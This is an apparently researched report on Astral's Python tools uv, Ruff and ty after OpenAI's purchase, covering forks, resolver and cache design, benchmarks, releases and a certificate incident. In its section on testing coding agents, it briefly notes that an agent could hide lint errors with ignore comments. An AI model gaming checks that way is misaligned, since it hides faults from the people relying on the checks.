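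kjksf answered that open-source projects lack money, not legal structures. As evidence, kjksf cited FFmpeg, which companies as rich as Google rely on. The project takes donations through a non-profit, but describes spending them mostly on travel and hardware, and not on salaries. mcdonje objected that Google had given FFmpeg many hours of its programmers' time, and that organisations behind Linux, the database SQLite and the programming language Zig do pay developers.

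Both have a point, and the answer for uv depends on whether a foundation forks it or OpenAI donates it. A foundation that started a fork would need perhaps $800,000 a year and probably a new name. If OpenAI donated uv, the foundation could keep the name and take over the official releases. giancarlostoro described the most generous version, in which OpenAI donates the project but keeps paying the developers. OpenAI would then be paying for a project it no longer controlled, so it has little reason to agree unless users start to leave. Neither OpenAI nor the Python Software Foundation appears to have taken up any of these proposals.

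### Forks made since March

uv had about 2,800 forks on GitHub before the announcement, according to Bite Code. Almost none were independent projects. A fork on GitHub is any copy of a project a user makes with a click, usually to prepare a change and send it back to the original project.

The most serious attempt at an independent version seems to be fyn. A programmer known as duriantaco published it on 23 March, four days after the announcement. PyPI (2026) lists two more releases, on 28 and 31 March. At launch, duriantaco advertised no telemetry, new features and fixes for old bugs as its advantages over uv (*fyn*).

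"Telemetry" here meant a description of the user's operating system, Python version and test environment, which uv sends to PyPI and other package indexes when it requests a package. PyPI uses this for its download statistics, and pip sends much the same information. duriantaco later changed the wording to "reduced package-index request metadata", which is more accurate because "telemetry" usually means data that a program sends about its users to the company that made it.

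fyn does add new features. It can run a project's routine tasks by name, update all its dependencies with one command, explain why a package is installed, and limit the disk space used by stored packages. These additions have also made it harder to switch. At first duriantaco called fyn a drop-in replacement and told users they could move freely between uv and fyn on the same project. This promise is missing from the description of a later release, fyn 0.10.16. Users have to rename the lockfile and a section of the project's settings, so a team could not easily have some members on uv and others on fyn.

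The latest known release of fyn, version 0.10.16, is at least its fifth. According to PyPI, duriantaco uploaded it with uv 0.12.4, so the maintainer of uv's main rival was still using uv to publish it. When fyn began, uv was still in its 0.10 series, so the upload probably came months after the first three releases. The project's GitHub page listed 8,754 commits in one copy and 8,925 in a later one. Nearly all of the first 8,754 came from uv's own history, and some of the 171 added later may have too.

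fyn therefore has releases, but there is little sign of a team. It belongs to one person's GitHub account. Ecosyste.ms' *fyn* (2026) recorded 304 stars, which are GitHub users' bookmarks, and four forks in mid-April. This is respectable for a project less than a month old, but if duriantaco lost interest, fyn's users might have nobody to turn to. They would have exchanged the risk of a careless company for the risk of a busy individual.

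The fork of *uv* by jmpnop has a different purpose, which is to let users install Python from sources other than the builds Astral maintains. A company could, for example, build and sign its own copies of Python and have every employee's uv fetch those. The fork has its own releases and installer, and it updates itself only from jmpnop's page. The rest of the code is Astral's, unchanged, and version 0.11.7-fork.1 is based on Astral's 0.11.7. If Astral stopped developing uv, jmpnop would have to start maintaining it or let the fork become outdated.

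No company or foundation appears to have started a fork. As one forum participant argued in March, nobody needs one while Astral puts in far more paid work than a fork could. Marsh still expects more small rivals. He imagined a near future in which ten people a day publish a new Python package manager written by AI agents, and he was not sure he could tell the good ones from the bad. Users would have the same difficulty, so a fork would need a reputation as well as working code.

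For now, users who want to leave uv would do better to move to an established tool than to a fork. Bite Code's author stays with uv partly because, after ten years of using pip and venv, going back to them would be easy. The handbook suggests testing the move in advance by exporting the project's lockfile in the standard format that other tools can read, then trying to install everything with pip. It also advises keeping settings in the standard sections of a project's configuration file where possible, because anyone switching tools would have to translate uv's own sections by hand. The handbook would stop recommending uv if OpenAI changed the licence, added mandatory data collection, put closed components on top of the open code, or let releases slow visibly.

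## uv: installing packages and managing environments

Any replacement for uv, whether a fork or another tool, would have to reproduce what uv does when a programmer runs two short commands. Someone writing a sales report might type `uv add pandas`, which installs pandas and everything it needs, and then `uv run report.py`, which runs the program.

### From the project file to a running program

uv begins with `pyproject.toml`, a text file that lists the packages a project needs and the versions of Python it supports. To find pandas's own dependencies, uv reads its metadata, a short description that a package's developers publish with each version.

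Most Python packages come as wheels, which are zip archives of files ready to go into an environment. PyPI offers each wheel's metadata as a separate small file, so uv can read it without downloading the wheel. Some other package sites don't, so uv fetches the table of contents at the end of the zip archive, and then only the part that holds the metadata. Wheels of PyTorch, a machine-learning package, take up hundreds of megabytes, but according to Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *how uv solves dependencies so fast*, uv gets what it needs from a few kilobytes. If this doesn't work, uv downloads the whole wheel. If there is no wheel, uv has to build one from the package's source code, which can take far longer than everything else.

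uv then looks for a set of versions that work together, which programmers call resolving the dependencies. It normally tries the newest version of each package first. According to Astral's *Resolver internals*, it usually finds a working set this way without having to reconsider any choice. While it is choosing a version of one package, uv fetches the metadata of others in the background.

uv records the package versions it chooses in a lockfile, `uv.lock`. Many Python tools produce lockfiles that work only on the kind of computer that made them, but uv's covers every operating system and Python version that the project supports. To do this, it sometimes has to include several versions of one package. In an example from Astral's *Resolution*, uv locks NumPy 1.24.4 for Python 3.8, NumPy 2.0.2 for Python 3.9 and NumPy 2.2.0 for anything newer. uv keeps to the locked versions unless someone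 asks for an upgrade or the project's requirements rule them out.

uv installs packages only after that. If pandas is not yet in uv's cache, a folder that all of a user's projects share, uv downloads the wheel and unpacks it there as the data arrives. It then links the files into the project's virtual environment. A link makes one file appear in two folders, so pandas is in both the cache and the environment but takes up disk space only once.

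`uv run report.py` checks that the project file, the lockfile and the environment match, and updates whatever is out of date before starting Python. A colleague who has just copied the project can run this command straight away, and uv will create the environment, install the packages and, if necessary, download Python.

### How the resolver backs out of a dead end

Sometimes the newest versions do not fit together. Suppose a project lists two made-up packages, charts and maps, which both depend on a third, colours. Each of the three has a version 1 and a version 2. charts 2 needs a version of colours below 2, while maps 2 needs colours 2 or later. The older charts 1 and maps 1 work with any version of colours. uv would proceed like this:

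1. It starts with charts, the first package on the list, and picks the newest version, charts 2. colours must now be below 2.
2. It picks the newest version of maps, maps 2. colours must now also be 2 or later.
3. No version of colours meets both conditions, so uv has reached a dead end.
4. It traces the conflict to charts 2 and maps 2, and records that no solution can contain both. It then returns to the point where it had chosen only charts 2.
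5. The record rules out maps 2, so uv picks maps 1. The only remaining condition on colours comes from charts 2, and uv picks colours 1.

uv chooses charts 2, maps 1 and colours 1 for the project because charts came first on the list. Charts 1, maps 2 and colours 2 would also be valid, and a different tool might choose them. A programmer who cared more about maps could require maps 2 in the project file, and uv would then use charts 1.

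Plain trial and error would do almost as well in an example this small, but the record of failed combinations helps when packages have hundreds of versions. *What makes uv slow?* (2026), a blog post by one of uv's developers, describes a case that users run into. boto3, the package for using Amazon's cloud services, gets a new release whenever those services change. It depends on botocore, which depends on a recent version of urllib3. If another package in the project needs an old urllib3, the resolver has to go back through many versions of boto3 and botocore to find a pair old enough to work with it.

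The order in which uv considers packages also matters. If it chooses a version of one package first and then has to reject many versions of another, it may search for a long time or end up with a very old release. So after five conflicts between the same two packages, uv reverses their order. If no solution exists, it uses its record of conflicts to write an error message that names the packages involved.

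The method is called PubGrub and comes from the package manager for Dart, another programming language.

### Where the speed comes from

Nesbitt (2025), in *how uv got so fast*, argues that most of uv's speed gain comes from better packaging standards and from work that uv skips. People often credit Rust, the language Astral wrote uv in, but Nesbitt attributes only a small part of the gain to it.

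For years, pip had to run a script inside some packages to find out which other packages they needed. The script might itself need other packages, and pip had no reliable way to find out which ones before running it. Python's developers fixed this in stages, through standards introduced between 2016 and 2022. PyPI began to offer separate metadata files in May 2023, nine months before uv came out. Nesbitt thinks nobody could have released a tool like uv in 2020.

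uv also skips jobs that pip does. It ignores pip's configuration files and a package format that has been obsolete for more than ten years. By default it does not convert the installed code into bytecode, the form that Python runs. Python has to do this when a program first imports the package, so some of the time saved during installation comes back on the first run.

uv also makes fewer requests by assuming that all wheels for a given release have the same dependencies. NumPy 2.3.2, for example, has 73 wheels for different systems and versions of Python, but uv makes one metadata request instead of 73. Python's standards do not require the dependencies to match, and a participant in *OpenAI to acquire Astral*, the Python forum thread about the sale, pointed out that uv can fail on unusual but valid packages. Astral knows of no major package whose current versions would cause problems. Proposals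 to make the assumption an official rule have failed so far. Real Python's *Python 3.15 Gets a Surprise RC3 and Other Python News* (2026) reports that Python has elected its first Packaging Council, which could reopen the question.

Some of uv's other methods would work in any programming language. uv downloads many packages at once, whereas pip downloaded them one after another at the time of Nesbitt's comparison. The shared cache saves downloads and copying, and PubGrub avoids repeating searches that have already failed.

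Rust helps in narrower ways. uv is a single program that starts at once, while pip has to start Python first, and again for each separate process it runs. Rust also makes it easier for several processor cores to work on the same data. uv stores most version numbers as single integers, so it can compare two of them in one step. The handbook says this alone made some tasks three to four times as fast, but only when uv spent most of its time choosing versions rather than using the network or disk.

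*What makes uv slow?*, written from inside the project, supports Nesbitt's view. The developers mostly adopt methods that have worked elsewhere, then measure, change something and measure again, though users often ask about hidden tricks or shortcuts. One measurement showed that uv read the same project file 131 times during a single command.

### What the cache costs

The shared cache can save or waste disk space, depending on how a programmer works. If ten projects use the same 500-megabyte package, separate copies would take up 5 gigabytes, while links to one cached copy take up 500 megabytes. But a programmer with one project who upgrades that package every month could have twelve unpacked versions in the cache after a year, taking up 6 gigabytes, though the project uses only one of them. The same twelve versions would usually take up less space in pip's cache, which holds compressed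 wheels. When someone in the forum thread praised uv for saving space, another participant complained about the space its cache took up, and both were probably right about their own computers.

Astral's *Caching* recommends periodically running `uv cache prune`, which removes entries that uv no longer uses. Running `uv cache clean` empties the entire cache, but this may free less space than expected because a file stays on the disk as long as any environment links to it. Astral is testing a more accurate estimate of the space a user would gain.

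Links usually work only within one file system, so if the cache and the project are on different drives, uv has to copy the files, which is slower and takes up twice the space. Astral also occasionally changes the cache format, after which a new version of uv may download packages again while the old entries stay on the disk.

### Benchmarks and their conditions

*What makes uv slow?* gives timings for three computers: a Linux desktop with a fibre connection and a fast solid-state disk, a Raspberry Pi 4B (a small, cheap computer) also on fibre, and a Windows laptop on wifi. Plotly is a package for drawing charts, and Airflow is a very large project for scheduling data-processing jobs, with 892 packages.

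| Task | Linux desktop | Raspberry Pi 4B | Windows laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install Plotly, empty cache | 0.31 s | 2.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Install Plotly, packages already in cache | 0.04 s | 0.12 s | 0.9 s |
| Install Airflow's locked packages, empty cache | 54 s | 10.5 min | not given |
| Start Python in the installed Airflow project | 0.17 s | 1.1 s | not given |

The cache made the Plotly installation almost eight times as fast on the desktop. Windows was slow partly because of its standard file system. On a drive with a newer file system, the time fell from 0.9 seconds to 0.45.

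uv's own speed hardly mattered for Airflow. Two packages had no suitable wheels, so uv had to build them from source, and the slower build took 44 of the 54 seconds. A faster installer would still have needed those 44 seconds unless someone had published a wheel.

The last row shows how much time `uv run` adds when there is nothing to install. Starting Python directly and printing a line of text took 10 to 15 milliseconds on the same desktop. The extra sixth of a second is unnoticeable in a single run, but a script that called `uv run` a thousand times in Airflow would take more than two and a half minutes longer. The delay is shorter in small projects, because most of Airflow's delay comes from the size of its lockfile and the number of its project files.

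The available comparisons with other tools are much older. Before releasing uv, Astral timed how long uv, pip-tools and Poetry took to resolve a project's dependencies, without installing anything. With an empty cache, pip-tools took 0.96 seconds, Poetry 0.90 and uv 0.19. With a full cache, pip-tools took 1.17 seconds, Poetry 0.61 and uv 0.019. Since pip-tools was slower with a full cache, the conditions of the two tests must have differed in some other way too. uv was about five times as fast as the other two tools with an empty cache, and about 30 to 60 times as fast with a full one.

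The common claim that uv is 10 to 100 times as fast as pip therefore seems to apply to people who have already used uv on the same computer. The advantage is probably much smaller on a blank test machine. Astral ran both tests itself, and pip has become faster since.

### Whether other tools can catch up

After OpenAI announced the purchase, Damian Shaw, a pip maintainer, replied in *OpenAI to acquire Astral* to people who feared losing uv. Shaw did not want anyone to stop using uv but suggested that they also invest in existing tools, and went through uv's advantages one by one.

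| What uv offers | Shaw's answer in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fast installation | Much of the speed comes from linking files out of a cache, and pip or another tool could do the same. |
| Fast handling of versions and metadata | packaging, a library that many tools share, had just become much faster, and more improvements were coming. |
| A more advanced resolver | Shaw was working on this for pip. A lockfile for all operating systems might need a new library. |
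| Lockfiles | pip could already write them in a standard format. Installing from them was the next step. |
| Syncing, which makes an environment match a list of packages exactly | pip-tools already did this, and Shaw thought that pip should too. |
| Help with a project's daily tasks | Poetry, Hatch, PDM and others provided this. |
| One tool for everything | Some of those tools already came close, and anyone could combine existing libraries behind one command. |

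Someone replied that the list left out uv's best feature. uv runs without Python, so it can install Python on a computer that has none. Another participant answered that developers could get the same effect by packaging pip with a private copy of Python. But this would change pip so much that somebody would probably have to pay for the work.

The same participant thought that existing tools could adopt everything uv had achieved if their maintainers wanted to and found the resources. uv had improved on pip because Astral paid a team to work on it full time. The maintainers of pip would have to rewrite each feature in Python because uv is written in Rust.

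pip has caught up on some of Shaw's points since then. The *Announcement* of packaging 26.1 and 26.2 describes them as up to twice as fast as version 26.0, which was itself three to five times as fast as its predecessor. Where both gains apply in full, handling version numbers now takes between a sixth and a tenth of the time it once did. Installation as a whole will have improved by less, since pip also spends time on downloading and copying.

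pip 26.1 came out on the same day and can install packages from a lockfile, though the feature is still experimental. Willison, in *What's new in pip 26.1*, locked two programs and all their dependencies with a single command, which produced a file of 519 lines. This release also made it easier to ignore packages that are only a few days old, which gives other people time to discover malicious ones. bitecode.dev's *What’s up Python?* (2026) summed up the release as pip "slowly trying to catch up with uv".

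The next version, pip 26.2, brought smaller improvements, such as an option to install a package's dependencies without the package itself. PyPA, the group of mostly volunteer developers behind pip, lists neither a cache that links files nor a new resolver among the highlights in its *Announcement* (2026).

The same announcement contains the best evidence on funding. Richard Si, who released pip 26.2, had a grant from the Python Software Foundation's packaging group to work on pip part-time for a few months. A colleague wrote that Si had made progress on difficult problems that no other active maintainer had enough time for. One was finding a more reliable way to build packages in separate environments, which is now available as an experimental feature. If one part-time developer could make such a difference, lack of money is a large part of what holds pip back. Astral, by comparison, had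 about 16 developers for its three tools.

Compatibility is an obstacle as well as money. Nesbitt notes that many people depend on pip's old and unusual behaviour, and its maintainers are reluctant to break anything for them. Astral could leave that behaviour out of uv from the start.

Other projects have adopted some of uv's methods. In August, Pipenv, an older tool for managing environments, added an experimental option to fetch lists of available packages concurrently and began storing the lists on disk (*pypi pipenv 2026.8.0*). In September, Poetry became able to remove packages without calling pip (Nesbitt, 2026, *This Week in Package Management*). It is unclear how far Hatch has caught up with uv since March. By then it already covered many of a project's daily tasks, but it can use uv to install packages, so some people who switch to Hatch still depend on Astral.

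uv gained a competitor from outside Python on 10 September, when pnpm (2026), a package manager for JavaScript, began to install Python packages in version 12.4. Eight days later, pnpm could also install a project's own Python code in a form that programmers can keep editing. This is convenient for a team that writes its website in JavaScript and its server in Python. Python support in pnpm is too new to tell whether many Python programmers will want it.

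Shaw was right that uv's methods are mostly available to others. The parts pip still lacks, such as the linked cache and a lockfile for all systems, also need the most work, and nobody seems to have promised long-term funding for them.

### Releases since the sale

Astral has continued to release new versions of uv about twice a week. Version 0.10.0 (*pypi uv 0.10.0*) came out in early February and 0.10.12 (*pypi uv 0.10.12* (2026)) on 19 March, the day of the announcement, which is a release every three to four days if Astral skipped no numbers. The 0.11 series started later in March and reached 0.11.13 on 10 May (*pypi uv 0.11.13* (2026)), at about the same rate. From 0.12.0 on 28 July to 0.12.9 on 1 September (*pypi uv 0.12.9* (2026)), Astral released a version roughly every four days.

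These figures fit Marsh's statement in June that the sale had not changed the rate of releases. They also show that the handbook's estimate of one release every two weeks was far too low, so a fork's maintainers would have more changes to keep up with than the handbook implies.

The number of releases is a poor measure of the work in them. The notes for 0.11.13 list two bug fixes and a new version of Python, while 0.12.0 contained several months of larger changes. It is also unclear whether outsiders contribute as much as they did before the sale, because the available contributor counts date from around that time and do not show how active contributors were from month to month.

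Astral's *Release 0.12.0* (2026) describes changes that made uv safer, more correct and more consistent with Python's standards, and warns that some could break existing setups. Willison's *uv 0.12.0* (2026) notes that uv now sets up new projects by default as packages that other people could install, and configures them to use uv_build, Astral's own program for producing wheels. Other installers can still handle these projects because they can download uv_build from PyPI, and a programmer can replace it by changing a few lines. But more new projects will now depend on a second Astral program that their authors didn't choose.

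Willison also wondered when Astral would consider uv ready for version 1.0. By convention, a version number below 1 means users should expect disruptive changes, which is awkward for a tool so many companies already use.

Some of the summer's releases included security fixes. Version 0.12.9 fixed a possible memory error when uv read metadata from an untrustworthy wheel. It also stopped uv from passing on a user's login details in some cases where one server redirected it to another. The same release sped up installations with an empty cache.

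Version 0.13.0 followed in early October. According to Nesbitt, it made Python 3.15 uv's default download and changed the cache format. It also became stricter about hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents that show whether anyone has altered it. uv had been ignoring the instruction to require hashes when it appeared in one kind of settings file, so some installations that used to work may now fail. An experimental option in the same release made building wheels up to 18% faster in Astral's tests.

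### The eMudhra certificates

Later in October, uv's maintainers had to respond urgently to a security failure at eMudhra, a company that issues digital certificates for websites. When uv connects to PyPI, it checks the site's certificate to make sure that it has reached the real PyPI. It accepts certificates from a list of trusted companies, which included eMudhra. eMudhra had created eight of the certificates it uses to vouch for websites so badly that anyone could work out their secret keys. An attacker with one of these keys could make a fake certificate for PyPI. If they also controlled the victim's network connection, for example in a café, they could replace real packages with malicious ones.

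Browsers could block the eight certificates without a new release, but uv needed one because Astral builds the list of trusted companies into the program. Astral updated the list in uv 0.13.4, and in 0.13.5 updated the versions of Python that uv downloads, which include a copy of pip with its own list. Nesbitt covered both releases on 24 October, along with fixes from dozens of other projects.

pip's maintainers released version 26.2.2 for the same reason, and Python's developers published three security releases on 21 October. van Kemenade (2026), in *Python 3.15.1, 3.14.9 and 3.13.17 are out*, told users to upgrade both pip and uv for every existing virtual environment. The post gives a command for upgrading pip that includes the hash of the correct file. An ordinary upgrade would have relied on the very certificates that people could no longer trust, but with the hash, pip can reject a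 fake.

Astral appears to have reacted about as quickly as the other projects. The incident also weakens the argument that uv could go for years without maintenance. An abandoned copy would still trust eMudhra's certificates, even if nothing in Python's packaging had changed. The repair mostly meant updating a list and publishing a new version, which a handful of maintainers could have done if they already had a working release system.

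### Signs of OpenAI's influence

There is no sign so far that Astral has added intrusive data collection to uv, changed its licence or built features that work only with Codex. Release notes from May, August and September describe ordinary fixes and improvements. uv sends package sites a description of the user's system, as it did before the sale. In autumn 2026, Vervloesem still listed the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences for Astral's tools.

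Tracking in uv would be hard to hide for long, because anyone can read the code and fyn's author has a particular reason to check it.

The clearest change in uv's direction is towards closer integration with Astral's other tools. In October the company added an experimental `uv check` command, which runs ty. Sklenka wrote that each tool should remain useful separately and work with other people's software, but that the tools should do more together. Closer integration may make it harder to replace uv alone, but it does not favour Codex, because programmers who use competing coding agents get the same command.

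## Ruff: linting and formatting code

uv deals mostly with code that other people have written, while Ruff works on the code that programmers write themselves. The command `ruff check` starts its linter, and `ruff format` starts its formatter.

### How Ruff finds mistakes

This ten-line program should add up some prices, round the total up and print it:

```
 1  import json
 2  import math
 3
 4  def add_price(price, prices=[]):
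 5      prices.append(price)
 6      return prices
 7
 8  basket = add_price(2.60)
 9  total = math.ceil(sum(basket))
10  print(totl)
```

It has three faults. Line 1 imports `json`, a module for reading and writing data, but nothing uses it. Line 10 misspells `total`, so Python will stop there with an error.

The fault in line 4 is harder to see. The function takes a price and a list to add it to, and if the caller gives no list, it uses the empty list `[]`. Python creates this list once, when it defines the function, and reuses it in later calls. The first call returns a list containing 2.60. A second call with a price of 1.20 would return both prices, although the programmer probably expected a new list. This program calls the function only once, so running it would not reveal the problem.

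Ruff first splits the text into names, numbers and symbols, then arranges them in a syntax tree, which shows how the parts of the program fit together. Line 8, for example, becomes an assignment with two branches. One holds the name `basket`, and the other holds a call to `add_price` with the number 2.60 beneath it.

Ruff then goes through the tree and notes where the program defines and uses each name. In this file, `json` is never used and `totl` is never defined. `print` and `sum` aren't defined in the file either, but Ruff has a list of Python's built-in names.

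Each rule looks for one pattern in this information. The rule for line 4 needs only the tree, where it looks for a function with a list, or another value that can change, as a default. Ruff reports the following:

| Line | Message | Can Ruff fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | F401: `json` imported but unused | Yes |
| 4 | B006: Do not use mutable data structures for argument defaults | Yes, if the user allows unsafe fixes |
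| 10 | F821: Undefined name `totl` | No |

The letters in a rule's code show which older tool the rule came from. F stands for Pyflakes, which is part of Flake8, and B for flake8-bugbear, a popular Flake8 plugin.

### Safe and unsafe fixes

`ruff check --fix` deletes line 1 of the example. This is a safe fix, which according to Astral's *The Ruff Linter* should leave the program's behaviour unchanged. Ruff can't repair line 10 because the code doesn't show whether the programmer mistyped `total` or forgot to define `totl`.

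Ruff repairs line 4 only if the user adds `--unsafe-fixes`. It then replaces the empty list with `None`, Python's value for "nothing", and adds two lines that create a new list whenever the caller didn't supply one. Most programmers would want this change, but some deliberately use the shared list to remember values between calls, and the fix would break their programs.

Astral gives an example in which an unsafe fix makes a program much faster. In the original code, `list(...)[0]` gets the first of about 100 million numbers by building a list of them all, which took 1.69 seconds in Astral's test. Ruff can replace it with `next(iter(...))`, which fetches only the first number and took 71 billionths of a second. If there are no numbers, the two versions fail with different errors, so a program that handles only the original error might crash after the fix.

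A fix labelled safe may still break code. Astral admits in its *FAQ* that it is hard to be certain about any change to Python code, and asks users to report safe fixes that break something. It also corrects the labels over time. The notes for version 0.15.21, copied in *chore(deps): update dependency ruff to ^0.15.0*, list a fix that Astral reclassified as unsafe.

### What the formatter does

The formatter also builds a syntax tree, but then rewrites the program in a standard layout. For example, it would change `{'tea':2.60,'milk' :1.20}` to `{"tea": 2.60, "milk": 1.20}`, and it splits most statements longer than 88 characters. In the ten-line program, it would only add a blank line before and after the function. It would leave the misspelled name, because finding mistakes is the linter's job. The linter also sorts import lines, so running only `ruff format` leaves them in their old order.

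Teams use a formatter to avoid discussing spacing and to ensure that comparisons between versions show only changes that matter. Astral therefore copied Black's style closely. On large projects that already used Black, such as Django, Astral found that Ruff left more than 99.9% of lines unchanged. Code that has never been through Black will show more differences between the two formatters, especially around comments at the ends of lines.

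Astral occasionally revises Ruff's formatting style. Version 0.15.0, released in February 2026, allowed an empty line at the start of a function and changed how Ruff splits some short functions across lines.

### Why one program replaced several

Flake8, isort, pyupgrade and Black each read and analysed the same files. A team also had to prevent them from undoing each other's changes, for example by setting isort to match Black's style. Ruff needs one installation and one settings file, and Astral tries to avoid lint rules that conflict with Ruff's formatter.

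Switching from Flake8 was also easy, because Ruff recognizes the comments programmers had already written to silence Flake8 and reuses most of its rule codes. According to Astral's *Ruff*, some of the linter's rules are direct translations of older tools into Rust. The formatter began as a fork of code from Rome, a set of JavaScript tools.

Speed was probably the main attraction. Nick Schrock, founder of the software company Elementl, timed Pylint at about 2.5 minutes on 250,000 lines of code, using four cores of an Apple M1 processor. Ruff took 0.4 seconds to check the company's entire codebase. Schrock called this nearly 1,000 times as fast, though the two times give a ratio of 375. The comparison is rough because Ruff had more code to check, but Pylint analyses code more deeply.

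Bryan Van de Ven, who helped create the charting package Bokeh, reported that Flake8 took about 20 seconds to check a project and Ruff took about 0.2. That made Ruff fast enough to run automatically on each of his commits. Both reports date from Ruff's early days, when it had fewer rules, and neither lists the rules used.

Astral claims as large a speedup for the formatter as for the linter. Ruff also saves its results and reuses them for files that haven't changed, so a second run is faster still. Rust probably matters more in Ruff than in uv, because Ruff spends most of its time on computation, while uv spends much of its time waiting for downloads. CodSpeed, a service that tracks the speed of programs, found that Ruff took about 0.08 milliseconds to split one test file into names and symbols and 0.41 milliseconds to apply a default set of rules to it.

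### What Ruff cannot do

Ruff doesn't support third-party plugins. In January 2026 Astral said it might still add a plugin system. It doesn't seem to have done so, because in late November it still said that it writes every rule itself, in Rust, as a built-in feature.

Outsiders can propose rules for Ruff, but according to Astral's *rule proposals*, a new rule should be useful to large numbers of Python developers. If a bank wanted a rule that only it needs, such as checking that every function that moves money also writes to a log, it would have to write the rule as a plugin for Flake8 or Pylint and run that tool alongside Ruff.

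Ruff also does little to work out what values a program handles. If line 8 of the example called `add_price()` without a price, Pylint could report the missing argument, but Ruff would not. Ruff would also miss a call that passes a number to a function that needs text. In January, Astral counted about 409 rules in Pylint, of which Ruff had at least 209. Many people have still replaced Pylint with Ruff, often alongside a type checker that finds some of what Ruff misses.

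Another limit is that Ruff examines each file largely on its own. If the example began with `from shop import *`, which imports every name from a file called `shop.py`, Ruff could warn only that `totl` might be undefined, because it wouldn't look inside `shop.py`. Astral seems content to leave such checks to ty, since it advises against proposing lint rules that duplicate what a type checker reports.

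### The new default rules

On 23 July 2026, Astral increased the number of rules Ruff applies by default from 59 to 413 (Westbrook, 2026, *Ruff v0.16.0*). It had last changed the default set in version 0.1.0, in October 2023. Since then, the total number of rules has grown from 708 to 968, and the share on by default has risen from 8% to 43%.

Some of the rules it turned on were old. B006, which flags line 4 of the example, dates from version 0.0.92, but users had to switch it on themselves. Until July, Ruff's default settings would have caught only two of the three faults in those ten lines. According to Westbrook, a larger default set was overdue because the rules that had been off included some for mistakes that crash a program immediately.

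An upgrade to 0.16.0 doesn't change a project's code by itself. It can still stop a team's work, because many teams have their test service reject any change for which `ruff check` reports a problem. Projects that list their rules under the `select` setting keep that list. Projects without such a list get the new rules, and so do those that only add to the defaults with `extend-select`. To restore the old set, a team can put these lines in its `ruff.toml` file:

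```
[lint]
select = ["E4", "E7", "E9", "F"]
```

In `pyproject.toml`, the first line has to be `[tool.ruff.lint]` instead. A team that wants the new rules but has no time to clean up old code can run `ruff check --add-noqa`, which adds a comment to every line that currently breaks a rule. Ruff then ignores those existing problems and reports only new ones.

The formatter now also formats Python examples inside Markdown files, where most projects keep their instructions. The release notes, copied in *pypi ruff 0.16.0* (2026), list this as a breaking change. Teams can avoid it by excluding `.md` files.

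Astral gave some warning. A June copy of its *Rules* describes the larger set as a preview that users could try, with a link to a discussion for feedback. People who had not followed that discussion could still be surprised. In *Ruff v0.16.0*, for example, Willison (2026) describes his surprise when several projects' automated checks began to fail. He had let the test machines install the newest version of Ruff. A lockfile would have delayed the problem until he chose to upgrade.

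Willison reacted positively. Ruff found 1,618 problems in sqlite-utils, a package for working with databases, and fixed 1,538 of them (95%) with one command that included unsafe fixes. He considered these fixes a small risk because the project has thorough tests on five versions of Python, but the risk would be greater for a project with few tests.

Willison described the problems Ruff found across his three biggest projects as minor. Three of the 80 problems left in sqlite-utils were a time without a time zone, code that catches every kind of error, and a line that fetches a value without using it. All three were in test files, where they would do little harm. Willison praised Ruff's explanations, but he is one experienced programmer, and teams with less time or weaker tests may have found the upgrade more annoying.

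Astral is also working on a clearer way to choose rules. The old codes show where a rule came from, which does not help a programmer decide whether to follow it. An experimental feature sorts the rules into nine categories by the kind of problem they find. "Correctness" covers code that is wrong, while "suspicious" includes B006 and other rules with legitimate exceptions. Both are on by default, as are complexity, performance and style. Security rules are off because they raise many false alarms. The other three categories, which contain mostly stylistic or very strict rules, are also off.

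### Development since the sale

Ruff's releases have continued at nearly the same rate since the announcement. Between version 0.15.0 on 3 February and 0.15.6 on 12 March, a week before the announcement, Astral published a new version about every six days. The 12 March date comes from *chore(deps): update dependency ruff to v0.15.6* (2025), an automated update request that includes Astral's release notes. The average gap grew to about eight days by 11 June, when version 0.15.17 came out (*github astral-sh/ruff 0.15.17* (2026)), and then fell to seven by 9 July. Version 0.16.6 was available by 5 September, again a rate of about one release a week. By late November Astral had reached 0.17.6.

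The numbers in the release notes also suggest steady activity. GitHub numbers a project's bug reports and proposed changes in a single sequence, which advanced by roughly 2,100 between the releases of 12 March and 11 June, or 23 a day, and by about 24 a day over the next four weeks. These figures include work on ty, whose code is in the same GitHub project. They are evidence against a collapse in activity after the sale, but they don't show whether outside contributors have become less active.

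Ruff's licence is still permissive. In November Astral listed it as MIT, without the Apache option that uv offers.

OpenAI's influence on Ruff's direction is harder to judge. Since 0.16.0, Ruff has shown its proposed change directly below each problem. Willison found it unsurprising, given Astral's new owner, that the output contained everything a coding agent would need. But the display helps people too, and Ruff could already show proposed changes through a separate option. Astral had also planned to reorganise the rules long before the sale. So far, Astral could plausibly have made all the changes in these releases as an independent company.

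### Whether linting helps coding agents

After Ruff's automatic fixes, Willison had Codex finish upgrading sqlite-utils and LLM, a tool for using language models. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, upgraded a third project, Datasette. This shows that agents from two competing companies can work with Ruff's reports, but not that the reports led to better programs, because Willison did not compare the results with code agents had written without a linter. In sqlite-utils, Ruff had also completed most of the upgrade before the agent started.

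A sound test would give the same agent the same tasks with and without Ruff, then check both sets of programs with tests the agent had not seen. Counting lint errors would not be enough, because an agent can hide an error with a comment telling Ruff to ignore it. Many of the 413 default rules also concern style, so following them may make code easier to read but no more likely to work. Rules such as the one for undefined names are more promising, because they can catch mistakes that could crash code the agent's own tests never run.

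## ty: checking types before code runs

Astral's ty works out what types of values a program handles, while Ruff does little of this. Programmers run ty with `ty check`.

### Annotations and inference

Python programmers can write down what type of value they expect. In this example, `price: float` marks the price as a number, and `-> float` marks the function's result as one:

```
def price_for_two(price: float) -> float:
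    return price * 2

print(price_for_two("2.60"))
```

These annotations are optional, and Python doesn't enforce them when it runs the program. The last line passes the text `"2.60"` instead of a number. Multiplying text by 2 repeats it, so Python prints `2.602.60` without raising an error. A type checker would report the mistake because the function's annotation specifies a number.

A checker also infers types that nobody wrote down. If the next line were `total = price_for_two(2.60)`, the checker would infer that `total` is a number, because the function is annotated as returning one. A few annotations can therefore be enough to check a lot of code.

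### How ty finds a misspelled key

The ty 1.0 announcement contains a longer example. In this version of it, with the names changed, a function adds a swimmer called Mia to a list, sorts everyone by time and returns the fastest three:

```
 1  from typing import TypedDict
 2
 3
 4  class Swimmer(TypedDict):
 5      name: str
 6      minutes: float
 7
 8
 9  def fastest(entries: list[Swimmer]) -> list[Swimmer]:
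10      by_time = sorted(
11          [*entries, {"name": "Mia", "minutes": 2.1}],
12          key=lambda entry: entry["minute"],
13      )
14      return by_time[:3]
```

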